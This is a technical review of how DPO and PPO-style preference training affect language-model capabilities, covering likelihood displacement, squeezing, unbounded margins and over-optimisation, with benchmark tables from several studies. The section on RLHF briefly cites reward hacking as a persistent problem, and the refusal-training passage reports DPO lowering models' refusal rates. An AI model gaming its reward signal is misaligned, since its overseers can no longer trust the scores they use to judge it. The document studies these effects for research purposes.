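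More importantly, this test measured only GSM8K, the task in the training data, so it can't show the alignment tax, which is how much capability the versions lost on other tasks. Only four of the 20 versions (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) have scores on general benchmarks, and those scores barely differ.

### A loss of 30 points on one task

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) found a much larger loss in a model of similar size. Yuan pre-registered the study, fixing the tests and their interpretation before the main runs. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, went through SFT on 862 examples about company filings to the US financial regulator, then trained on 549 preference pairs from the same field.

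Unlike standard DPO, the training used the average log-probability per token, so that long responses would not dominate, and added an SFT loss on the chosen responses as a retention term. It used LoRA, which trained only 0.034% as many weights as the model contains.

Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In extraction, the model reads a passage and returns the company's stock symbol, the section and the filing date. In tool calling, it writes a command in JSON, a structured format. In routing, it assigns a query to one of five categories by writing a label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

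The study used equivalence tests with a margin of 5 points, or 8 questions out of 160. A task counted as preserved only if it met three conditions. The 90% confidence interval had to lie within the margin when calculated from the variation between the eight training runs, and also when calculated from the variation between questions. Finally, at least seven of the eight runs had to stay within 5 points of the starting score.

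| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Runs within 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| Tool calling | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

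Extraction passed. Tool calling narrowly failed because one of its two intervals reached −5.31, just beyond the 5-point margin. Both intervals lie entirely below zero, so the loss is probably real, and it may be slightly more than 5 points. Most of the new errors were wrong stock symbols, though the model usually still chose the right tool. Routing fell far outside the margin in every run.

The result is fairly robust to how the runs were chosen. Yuan had seen two of the eight runs in a pilot, but excluding them changes none of the verdicts. The pre-registration is weaker than a public one because the repository only became public in October 2026 and nobody independently recorded the earlier dates.

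#### A collapse that came from the scoring

In the pilot, extraction also seemed to collapse partway through training, because the scoring program required an exact match and rejected "1" where the expected answer was "Item 1". Before the main runs, Yuan adopted a more lenient rule that counted the two forms as equal. Average accuracy at that stage of the main runs was 98.8% under this rule and would have been 61.6% under the exact-match rule.

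The routing loss cannot be dismissed in the same way. At the end of training, the model chose a valid but wrong category for 25.8% of queries. For another 10.6% it gave no valid label, often inventing one in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. The share of invalid labels had fallen from 19.6% midway through training, but the share of wrong categories kept rising.

#### Why routing suffered most

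About two thirds of the preference pairs favoured analytical answers of around 200 words over shorter versions with the figures removed. The rest concerned tool calls. Yuan suggests that routing suffered because its one-label answers are so unlike the long prose that training rewarded. But extraction did not suffer in the same way, though it also needs short answers and had no preference pairs of its own. At least half of the extraction questions shared a company and filing section with some preference pair, which may have helped.

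Another difference is that the SFT examples had included tool calls and routing labels but nothing in the extraction format, so the two tasks that lost accuracy were the ones the model had practised in SFT. This would fit an experiment by Pentyala and colleagues, cited in the survey by Liu and colleagues, in which DPO after SFT conflicted with patterns the model had learned during SFT. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

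The study also lacks controls that would show what caused the loss. Yuan did not train a model without the retention term, so the term's effect is unknown. The experiment also did not include SFT on the chosen responses alone, which would show whether the model loses its routing ability without any DPO. The 30-point loss is the result of this particular recipe, and it isn't clear how much of it is due to DPO.

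This study used a learning rate 50 times that of Li's 7-billion-parameter runs, which also used LoRA, and most of its preference pairs taught a style of answer that did not suit the routing task. Either difference could explain why it found a severe loss and Li's study found almost none. The kind of test also matters, because routing requires the model to write an exact label, while Li's general benchmarks do not require it to write anything.

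### What changed between SFT and DPO in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its models' scores after every training stage. Unlike small experiments, these scores show what happens when a developer has the time and data to do DPO well. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and applied SFT, then DPO with length normalisation, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the same sequence of stages to the institute's own pretrained models, producing Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which reason at length first.

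The table gives the change in each score from the SFT model to the DPO model:

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 405B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Olmo 3 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | +4.2 | +4.8 | +3.9 | +3.9 |
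| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | −1.0 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +18.3 | +13.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| MATH | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 | +14.5 | +12.2 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −2.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +3.1 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 | +21.5 | +27.5 | +6.7 | +9.5 |
| Safety | −5.9 | −5.4 | −2.2 | +0.4 | −3.2 | +1.9 | +0.5 |

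In the first five rows, DPO raised the average in six of the seven models and left it unchanged in Tülu 3 405B. The alignment tax was therefore negative for most of these models. They also improved greatly at chat, with Tülu 3 8B, for example, rising from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

Some models lost points on individual benchmarks, which the average does not show. Tülu 3 405B fell from 63.4 to 59.9 on MATH, and Tülu 3 70B lost 3.1 points on DROP, the reading test with counting and arithmetic. On LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, the two Think models gained 7.3 and 6.1 points, but Olmo 3 Instruct 7B fell from 20.0 to 18.8.

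Some of the small changes are noise. Ettinger and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.88 points on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH across repeated evaluations. The 2-point fall on MATH in Olmo 3 Think 7B is therefore too large to be evaluation noise, but the 0.4-point fall on IFEval in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model is within it. For Think 32B, the IFEval loss is 3.3 points in one table of the same report and 1.4 in another.

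Safety fell in four of the seven models, including all three Tülu 3 models. In Tülu 3 8B, it dropped from 93.1 to 87.2. Benchmarks usually treat safety as part of alignment, so a count of capability losses alone would leave out this decline. Here DPO improved chat and most capabilities but weakened another part of alignment.

#### Why capability rose

These developers used DPO to teach capabilities as well as good behaviour. Both sets of preference data include mathematics, programming and precise instructions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated many of the chosen responses with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones with a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Further SFT on the larger model's responses made the Think model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it.

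MATH and HumanEval+ therefore test skills that the preference data covered, much as GSM8K did in Li's experiments. The gains on these benchmarks show that DPO can add capability, but not that it preserves abilities the data leave out. Applying DPO only to make a model more harmless is unlikely to produce the same gains, and Kim and colleagues' 5.42-point loss came from that kind of training.

Ettinger and colleagues also selected the published models partly by their scores on these benchmarks, after trying several learning rates and amounts of preference data. Runs that lost a lot of capability would therefore not appear in the table.

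Reinforcement learning after DPO reversed some of the losses and caused others. In Tülu 3 405B, it raised MATH from 59.9 to 67.3. In Olmo 3 Think 32B, it raised IFEval from 80.6 to 89.0, and a longer run reached 93.8. But factual recall, measured by PopQA, fell from 37.0 to 31.9 in the same model and from 20.7 to 14.1 in Olmo 3 Instruct 7B. Both drops are larger than any PopQA loss during DPO. Many of the rewards came from programs that checked answers, so this was not classic RLHF.

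### How much the settings matter

Lambert and colleagues also reported runs that did not work. They started from an early SFT model with an average benchmark score of 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, with several algorithms and settings:

| Method | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | – | – | 55.7 |
| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
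| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| PPO, weaker KL penalty | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO, stronger KL penalty | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |

The DPO runs in this table use the same learning rate. Values of $\beta$ are not comparable between methods. With length normalisation and three passes, there was no change at $\beta = 15$ and a loss of 8.9 points at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 5$, three passes led to a loss of 2.3 points, while one pass led to a gain of 1.6. All runs used the same data and starting model, so a developer could have reported either a severe loss or a small gain from the same method, depending on these settings.

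The average combines capability scores with chat and safety scores, so it does not isolate the alignment tax. However, the spread fits Mahadik and colleagues' finding that DPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

### Does RLHF lose less?

Very few studies compare DPO with reward-model RLHF on retained capability, and the available ones do not match the two methods on alignment gain.

Lambert and colleagues ran a fuller comparison later in the development of Tülu 3. They trained a reward model on the preference pairs used for DPO, then ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO had a slightly lower average score than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They did not tune the reward model, and said that more tuning might well improve PPO. As in the table above, the average includes alignment benchmarks, so two models with similar averages could have lost different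 amounts of capability.

*CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting after several kinds of post-training, measured losses more directly. In a preliminary experiment in the legal domain, GRPO lowered scores by about 4% on average relative to the original model, similar to the loss from DPO. GRPO mainly affected how the models answered, especially how well they followed instructions and kept to a required format, and did little damage to what they could do or were willing to do. This suggests that switching from DPO to reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent capability loss, but the experiment covered only one domain and did not compare the methods at equal levels of improvement.

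*StatLLaMA* (2026) describes an attempt to build a small language model specialised in statistics. SFT weakened the model's general abilities, but DPO restored much of its performance on GSM8K and ARC while keeping or slightly improving its statistics score. One GRPO setting severely damaged performance on ARC, but the two methods mostly started from different SFT models, so the comparison is suggestive at best. However, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Thakkar and colleagues found that with mixed preference data, DPO degraded performance much more than SFT did.

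The 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues is the closest thing to a matched comparison. DPO and PPO reached about the same average alignment score, but PPO did better at reasoning and programming. This is modest evidence that PPO reduces capability less than DPO, or increases it more, for the same improvement in alignment.

But the match was accidental and holds only for the average, since PPO's models were safer and less truthful than DPO's. Also, PPO's advantage in reasoning and programming may come from training on fresh responses rather than from the reward model or the reinforcement learning algorithm.

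## What in the DPO loss can damage a model's abilities?

The DPO loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Training can therefore lower the loss while helping the model, barely affecting it, or damaging it. Researchers have described several ways this damage could happen, but most of their experiments measure probabilities, refusals or chat quality, and few measure capability directly.

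### Equal losses, different models

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, and that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Two trained policies could then look like this:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −38 | −40 | +2 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
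| Policy B | −45 | −47 | −5 | −9 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

Policy A makes the chosen response about 7 times more likely than before. Policy B makes it about 148 times less likely, but makes the rejected response about 8,100 times less likely. Both policies have the same margin and therefore the same loss, so the DPO loss does not favour A.

Policy B shows likelihood displacement, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The effect is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked 92,900 chosen summaries while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and many had become much less likely after one pass over the data.

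When a response becomes less likely, other responses gain the probability it loses, but the amount is tiny, since a log-probability of −40 is a chance of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The change matters more for individual tokens. If the response has 40 tokens and the fall of 5 in log-probability is spread evenly, a typical token drops from 37% to 32%, and other tokens gain those 5 points at each position. The same parameters produce the rest of the model's text, so the shift can affect answers that aren't in the preference data.

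### Why both responses can fall

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_l$ that of the rejected response's. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

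The chosen response loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 4, so the gap between them still widens by 3. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. Gradient entanglement can also make both responses more likely, which is a problem if the rejected one is unsafe.

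Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, so they are the most exposed. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that a program can compute without training. It uses hidden embeddings, the vectors that the network computes from the text so far, just before it scores the possible next tokens. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

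$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Groups with higher scores always caused more displacement. It was severe for high-scoring pairs, while training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Length may partly explain why the score did, because high-scoring pairs often have a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one.

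### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues also studied the simplest possible case, in which DPO trains on one prompt and each response is a single token. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
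| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No, after a space | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |

They call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B was benign, because the model still said yes, but with different spelling or spacing. Displacement was catastrophic in OLMo-1B, where training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

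This can happen because a model scores each token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the hidden embedding. Training on the pair shifts the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. What the two vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what the chosen token means.

In a hypothetical example, "Yes" sits at 1 on a scale, "No" at −1 and "Never", being more emphatic, at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts its hidden embedding up the scale, which is also the direction of "Yes". If the model starts with probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", a shift of 2 changes them to 24%, 0.4% and 76%. The DPO loss falls because "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

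### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled them. A refusal counted as better than a harmful answer, and a reward model broke ties.

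| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO was raising the probability of one refusal relative to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates no longer fell. Adding a retention term also prevented the fall, although it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

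Refusal rates also dropped when both answers in every training pair were harmful, which fits the explanation less well. If probability moves away from both answers, one might expect refusals to become more likely. Similarity seems to predict that displacement will occur, but not which answers will become more likely, which Razin and colleagues say is hard to predict in general.

Refusal is part of alignment, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about capability. But mathematics has a similar structure, because a correct solution and a faulty one may differ in a single step. Any text before that step has the same log-probability in both responses and cancels out of the loss. After it, the rejected solution may contain many steps that would also belong in a correct solution, and DPO lowers the probability of those steps too. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026)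 cites four earlier papers that found worse mathematics and reasoning after DPO, and notes that only a few responses are correct in these tasks. Lowering the probability of a correct answer can therefore do more harm than in chat, where a paraphrase can take its place.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way good responses can lose probability. The softmax, which turns a model's scores for the next token into probabilities, can cause this even when the chosen and rejected responses are quite different.

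Consider a training step of size $\eta$ that only lowers the log-probability of one rejected token. Let $p_l$ be that token's probability and $p_i$ the probability of any other token. The scores change as follows:

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i$$

Every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has. The softmax then rescales everything to add up to 1, so a token whose score rose only a little can end up less likely than before. With four possible tokens and $\eta = 1$, the result depends a great deal on which token the step lowers:

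| Token | Before | After a step lowering D | After a step lowering A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering D reduces its probability by only 0.8 points, yet A gains 10.3 points, nearly all from B and C. Lowering A spreads its probability over the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration of probability on the most likely token the squeezing effect, and show that it gets worse when the rejected token is already unlikely. Rejected tokens are often unlikely in offline DPO, where people or other models wrote the responses.

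A DPO step also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. At the token where the two responses first differ, the upward and downward pushes act on the same set of scores, so their side effects on A, B and C cancel and the chosen token gains. After that point, the rejected tokens follow different text from the chosen ones, so no upward push balances the squeeze there. The squeeze can then spread to other text through shared parameters.

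In experiments with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, Ren and Sutherland found that the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and several other kinds of text all became less likely during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position of the chosen response. In the run they plot, this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was putting much more probability on the tokens that were already most likely, which could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. Developers normally use fewer than eight passes, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

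They also tested the explanation by making the rejected responses less unlikely before DPO. They trained one model on both the chosen and the rejected responses during SFT, and another on only the chosen ones. Before DPO, the model trained on both won 47% of comparisons against the other, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This reversal supports the explanation, because we would not otherwise expect training on worse answers to improve a model.

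Displacement is the observed fall in the chosen response's probability, and squeezing is one possible cause of it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, however, uses both names for the same phenomenon. DPO gives less weight to pairs that it already ranks correctly, which should limit squeezing. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, argues that this weight often shrinks too little when the rejected response is obviously bad.

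### Margins without a limit

With one label per pair, a larger margin always lowers the loss. If no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, a flexible enough model can widen every margin at once. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that in this case the margin that minimises the loss is infinite for every positive $\beta$. They write that $\beta$ can limit how fast the margins grow but "cannot alter the final destination".

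They proved this for a policy with a separate parameter for each response. For such a policy, as in the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, the loss can reach its minimum with nearly all the probability on text that is not in the data, and the chosen responses can have a probability as low as one in a billion.

Fisch and colleagues also worked out what that text would be in a simpler model that ignores word order. There, DPO moves probability from the chosen response to a string that repeats the token whose count in the chosen response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. If the chosen response has one more "therefore" than the rejected one and otherwise differs very little, that string is "therefore therefore therefore". Real language models take word order into account, so this example illustrates what the loss permits but doesn't predict what they will do.

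In practice, the margin's growth slows quickly. A pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to about 0.0025 at a margin of 6. If nothing else changes, each further unit of margin eventually takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. But even moderate margins can require large changes to the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 6 requires the chosen response to gain 60 in log-probability relative to the rejected one, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about $10^{26}$.

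Stopping early limits the growth, but the best time to stop differs between pairs. In Fisch and colleagues' simple model, the chosen response deteriorates faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs may leave too little training to learn from the others.

A model can lose an ability even if DPO does not make the chosen responses less likely. In Yuan's study, routing accuracy fell by 30 points even though a retention term kept the chosen responses about as likely as before. More than 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected text.

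### Over-optimisation

If the loss keeps improving after the answers have stopped getting better, further training can make the answers worse. In RLHF this is called over-optimisation, and it happens when the policy's score on the reward model rises while the real quality of its answers falls. DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) reports the same pattern in DPO.

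"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. When $\beta$ was low, so that the loss only weakly constrained the model to stay close to the reference, most runs of the largest model performed best after a quarter of an epoch, and the smallest model deteriorated almost immediately.

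A formula that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF also described these results. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, then quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and declines beyond it. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

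For DPO, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate, so they were little help in detecting the decline. Penalising length did not fix the decline, although small models relied heavily on length as a shortcut. IPO, which sets a fixed target for each margin, declined less than DPO and showed almost no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. This suggests that unlimited margins are part of the cause.

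They can't be the whole cause, because the loss can have more than one minimum even when the best margin is finite. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. If the first two responses start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. The model can give them 50% each, or give them almost no probability and the third response nearly all of it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum when the comparisons and the reference model cover every possible response, but real datasets fall far short of that coverage.

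These experiments measured the quality of summaries, so they don't tell us when mathematics or programming would begin to suffer.

### Does a larger margin mean less capability?

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for a direct link between margins and capability by training three base models with about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-1.5) at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps.

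Pollanen measured capability with 14 short probes, three of which tested logic. Each probe compares the log-probability per token of a correct answer with that of a wrong one, and a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. In LLaMA-2, the correlation between the DPO margin and the average logic score was −0.91, so runs with larger margins scored lower on logic. In Mistral, it was +0.27. As $\beta$ varied, Mistral's logic score changed sign over a narrow range, LLaMA-2's stayed negative, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly.

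Some of the Mistral results were:

| $\beta$ | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | DPO margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +2.81 | +4.44 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | +2.34 | −0.62 | 3.1 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | +2.67 | −1.11 | 7.3 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | +2.67 | −1.17 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | +2.47 | −1.24 | 8.3 |

Pollanen concludes that choosing a model by its margin can select one with impaired reasoning. The striking correlation is weak evidence that reasoning got worse, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far they move. Pollanen describes LLaMA-2's logic scores as flat. The scores were also negative at every $\beta$, so on average the model favoured the wrong answers throughout.

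Three probes are too few to represent logic, and averaging them can mislead. In Mistral, one probe was positive at every $\beta$, another was never positive, and the third was positive only at $\beta = 0.001$. The model got two of the three probes right at that setting, more than at any other, even though its average logic score was lowest there. Most of the sweep also used a single random seed, so repeating a run could reverse the result near the points where the score changed sign.

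The margins are also hard to compare. If they include the factor $\beta$, as is usual, a margin of 1.4 at $\beta = 0.0005$ means a gap of 2,800 in log-probability, while a margin of 8.3 at $\beta = 0.1$ means a gap of 83. The model with the larger margin would have moved much less. Pollanen treats a higher $\beta$ as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, but most researchers treat it as a stronger constraint to stay close to the reference model.

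The study also reports that Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at $\beta = 0.02$ while its logic score was "strongly negative", and interprets this as a sign that benchmarks can hide damage to reasoning. But the logic score at that setting was −0.02, practically zero. It also rests on only three comparisons of probabilities, whereas GSM8K tests many written answers, so GSM8K is the better guide to what the model can do when the two results conflict. The probes might still detect an early change that the benchmark misses, but finding out would take many more probes, along with tests of written answers.

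Pollanen also trained Mistral at $\beta = 0.02$ and then at 0.01, and compared it with a model trained only at 0.01. The average logic score over five seeds was −0.12 for the model trained at both values and +0.29 for the model trained only at 0.01. Training at both values also doubled the number of training steps, so the lower score may come from longer training. The narrower advice not to choose a model by its margin is well supported, because Rafailov and colleagues found the same for win rates.

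### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the chosen response's probability is often a normal part of successful training. Developers commonly train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses first, so that those responses resemble samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

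The average therefore must fall as soon as the policy differs at all from the reference model. In the experiments, win rates rose while the chosen responses were becoming less likely, and declined only after their likelihood had fallen past a certain point.

Pushing down rejected text may even be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of the DPO loss that raises the probability of chosen responses from the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. On text like the training data, most of the effect came from raising chosen responses. Lowering rejected ones had its effect later in training and on unfamiliar text, which may be one reason DPO generalises better than SFT. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement is probably benign in much general chat training, given how often DPO improves models there. The gains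 in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 support this.

The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable, as when a task requires a correct number, a working program or one exact label. It is also greater when the two responses in a pair are nearly the same and the main alternative is their opposite, as in the refusal experiment. Long training and a small $\beta$ allow larger changes of every kind. None of these conditions is visible in the loss, so a developer has to test what the model writes.

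### How PPO fails instead

Reinforcement learning with a reward model avoids some of these problems but has others. If probability moves to repeated phrases or harmful answers during PPO training, these begin to appear in the sampled responses, and an accurate reward model gives them low scores. Standard DPO lacks this check because it doesn't sample responses from the model during training.

Fisch and colleagues add that a reward model always gives finite scores, so the best policy has finite margins. This limit is fairly loose. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 3, the best policy still raises the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of about $10^{13}$. The scores are easier to control, since developers can regularise a reward model or combine several before policy training.

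PPO's weakness is that its check is only as good as the reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that RLHF assumes the reward model will remain accurate on the new text that the policy writes. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, PPO will find such answers by sampling and make them more common. The reward model may also have learned a false cue, such as treating length as quality. The KL penalty is meant to limit this, but Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, still list such reward hacking among the field's persistent problems.

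Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some responses, so it can have the same side effects. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis behind the squeezing effect to GRPO, which pushes down responses that score below the average for their prompt, and proposes a score for finding the harmful tokens before each update. Because GRPO samples its responses from the current policy, the ones it pushes down are usually fairly likely to begin with, which should make the squeezing effect milder than in offline DPO.

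## Does learning from the model's own outputs protect its capabilities?

Training on responses the model has just written, called on-policy data, seems to explain much of why reinforcement learning beats offline DPO in chat quality. If it also keeps the model close to where it started, RLHF should also preserve more capability than offline DPO. Several groups have found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than SFT, and most credit on-policy data. But a more tightly controlled experiment suggests that the learning rate matters more.

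### Why a model's own text might be safer

SFT raises the score of each token in a training response in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1%, but only 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90%. Text by another author contains many unlikely tokens, so imitating it changes the model a lot. A model that trains on its own samples generates the 1% token only about once in a hundred attempts. Most of its training text is therefore already likely under the model, and the reward only makes some of these responses more common and others rarer.

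Offline DPO falls somewhere in between. Its response pairs may come from people or other models, but training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and these effects partly cancel where the two are similar. DPO also uses a reference model to discourage drift from the original model, which SFT doesn't. Evidence about SFT therefore doesn't automatically apply to DPO.

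### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on four tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. The reinforcement learning objective had no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

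One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the Pareto frontiers of GRPO and SFT, plotting the new skill against scores on old benchmarks. With GRPO, the old scores barely changed as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell, and in mathematics they fell sharply even when the new skill improved only slightly. The SFT solutions in mathematics came from DeepSeek's R1, so they were probably quite unlike what a 3-billion-parameter model would write. On chemistry, SFT showed the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

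To find out what drives forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy experiment that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small network to classify images of clothing and to identify whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of a 4, so the network could be fully accurate in many different ways. The SFT labels required one arbitrary set of answers, such as 0 for every even digit, while reinforcement learning allowed any correct answer.

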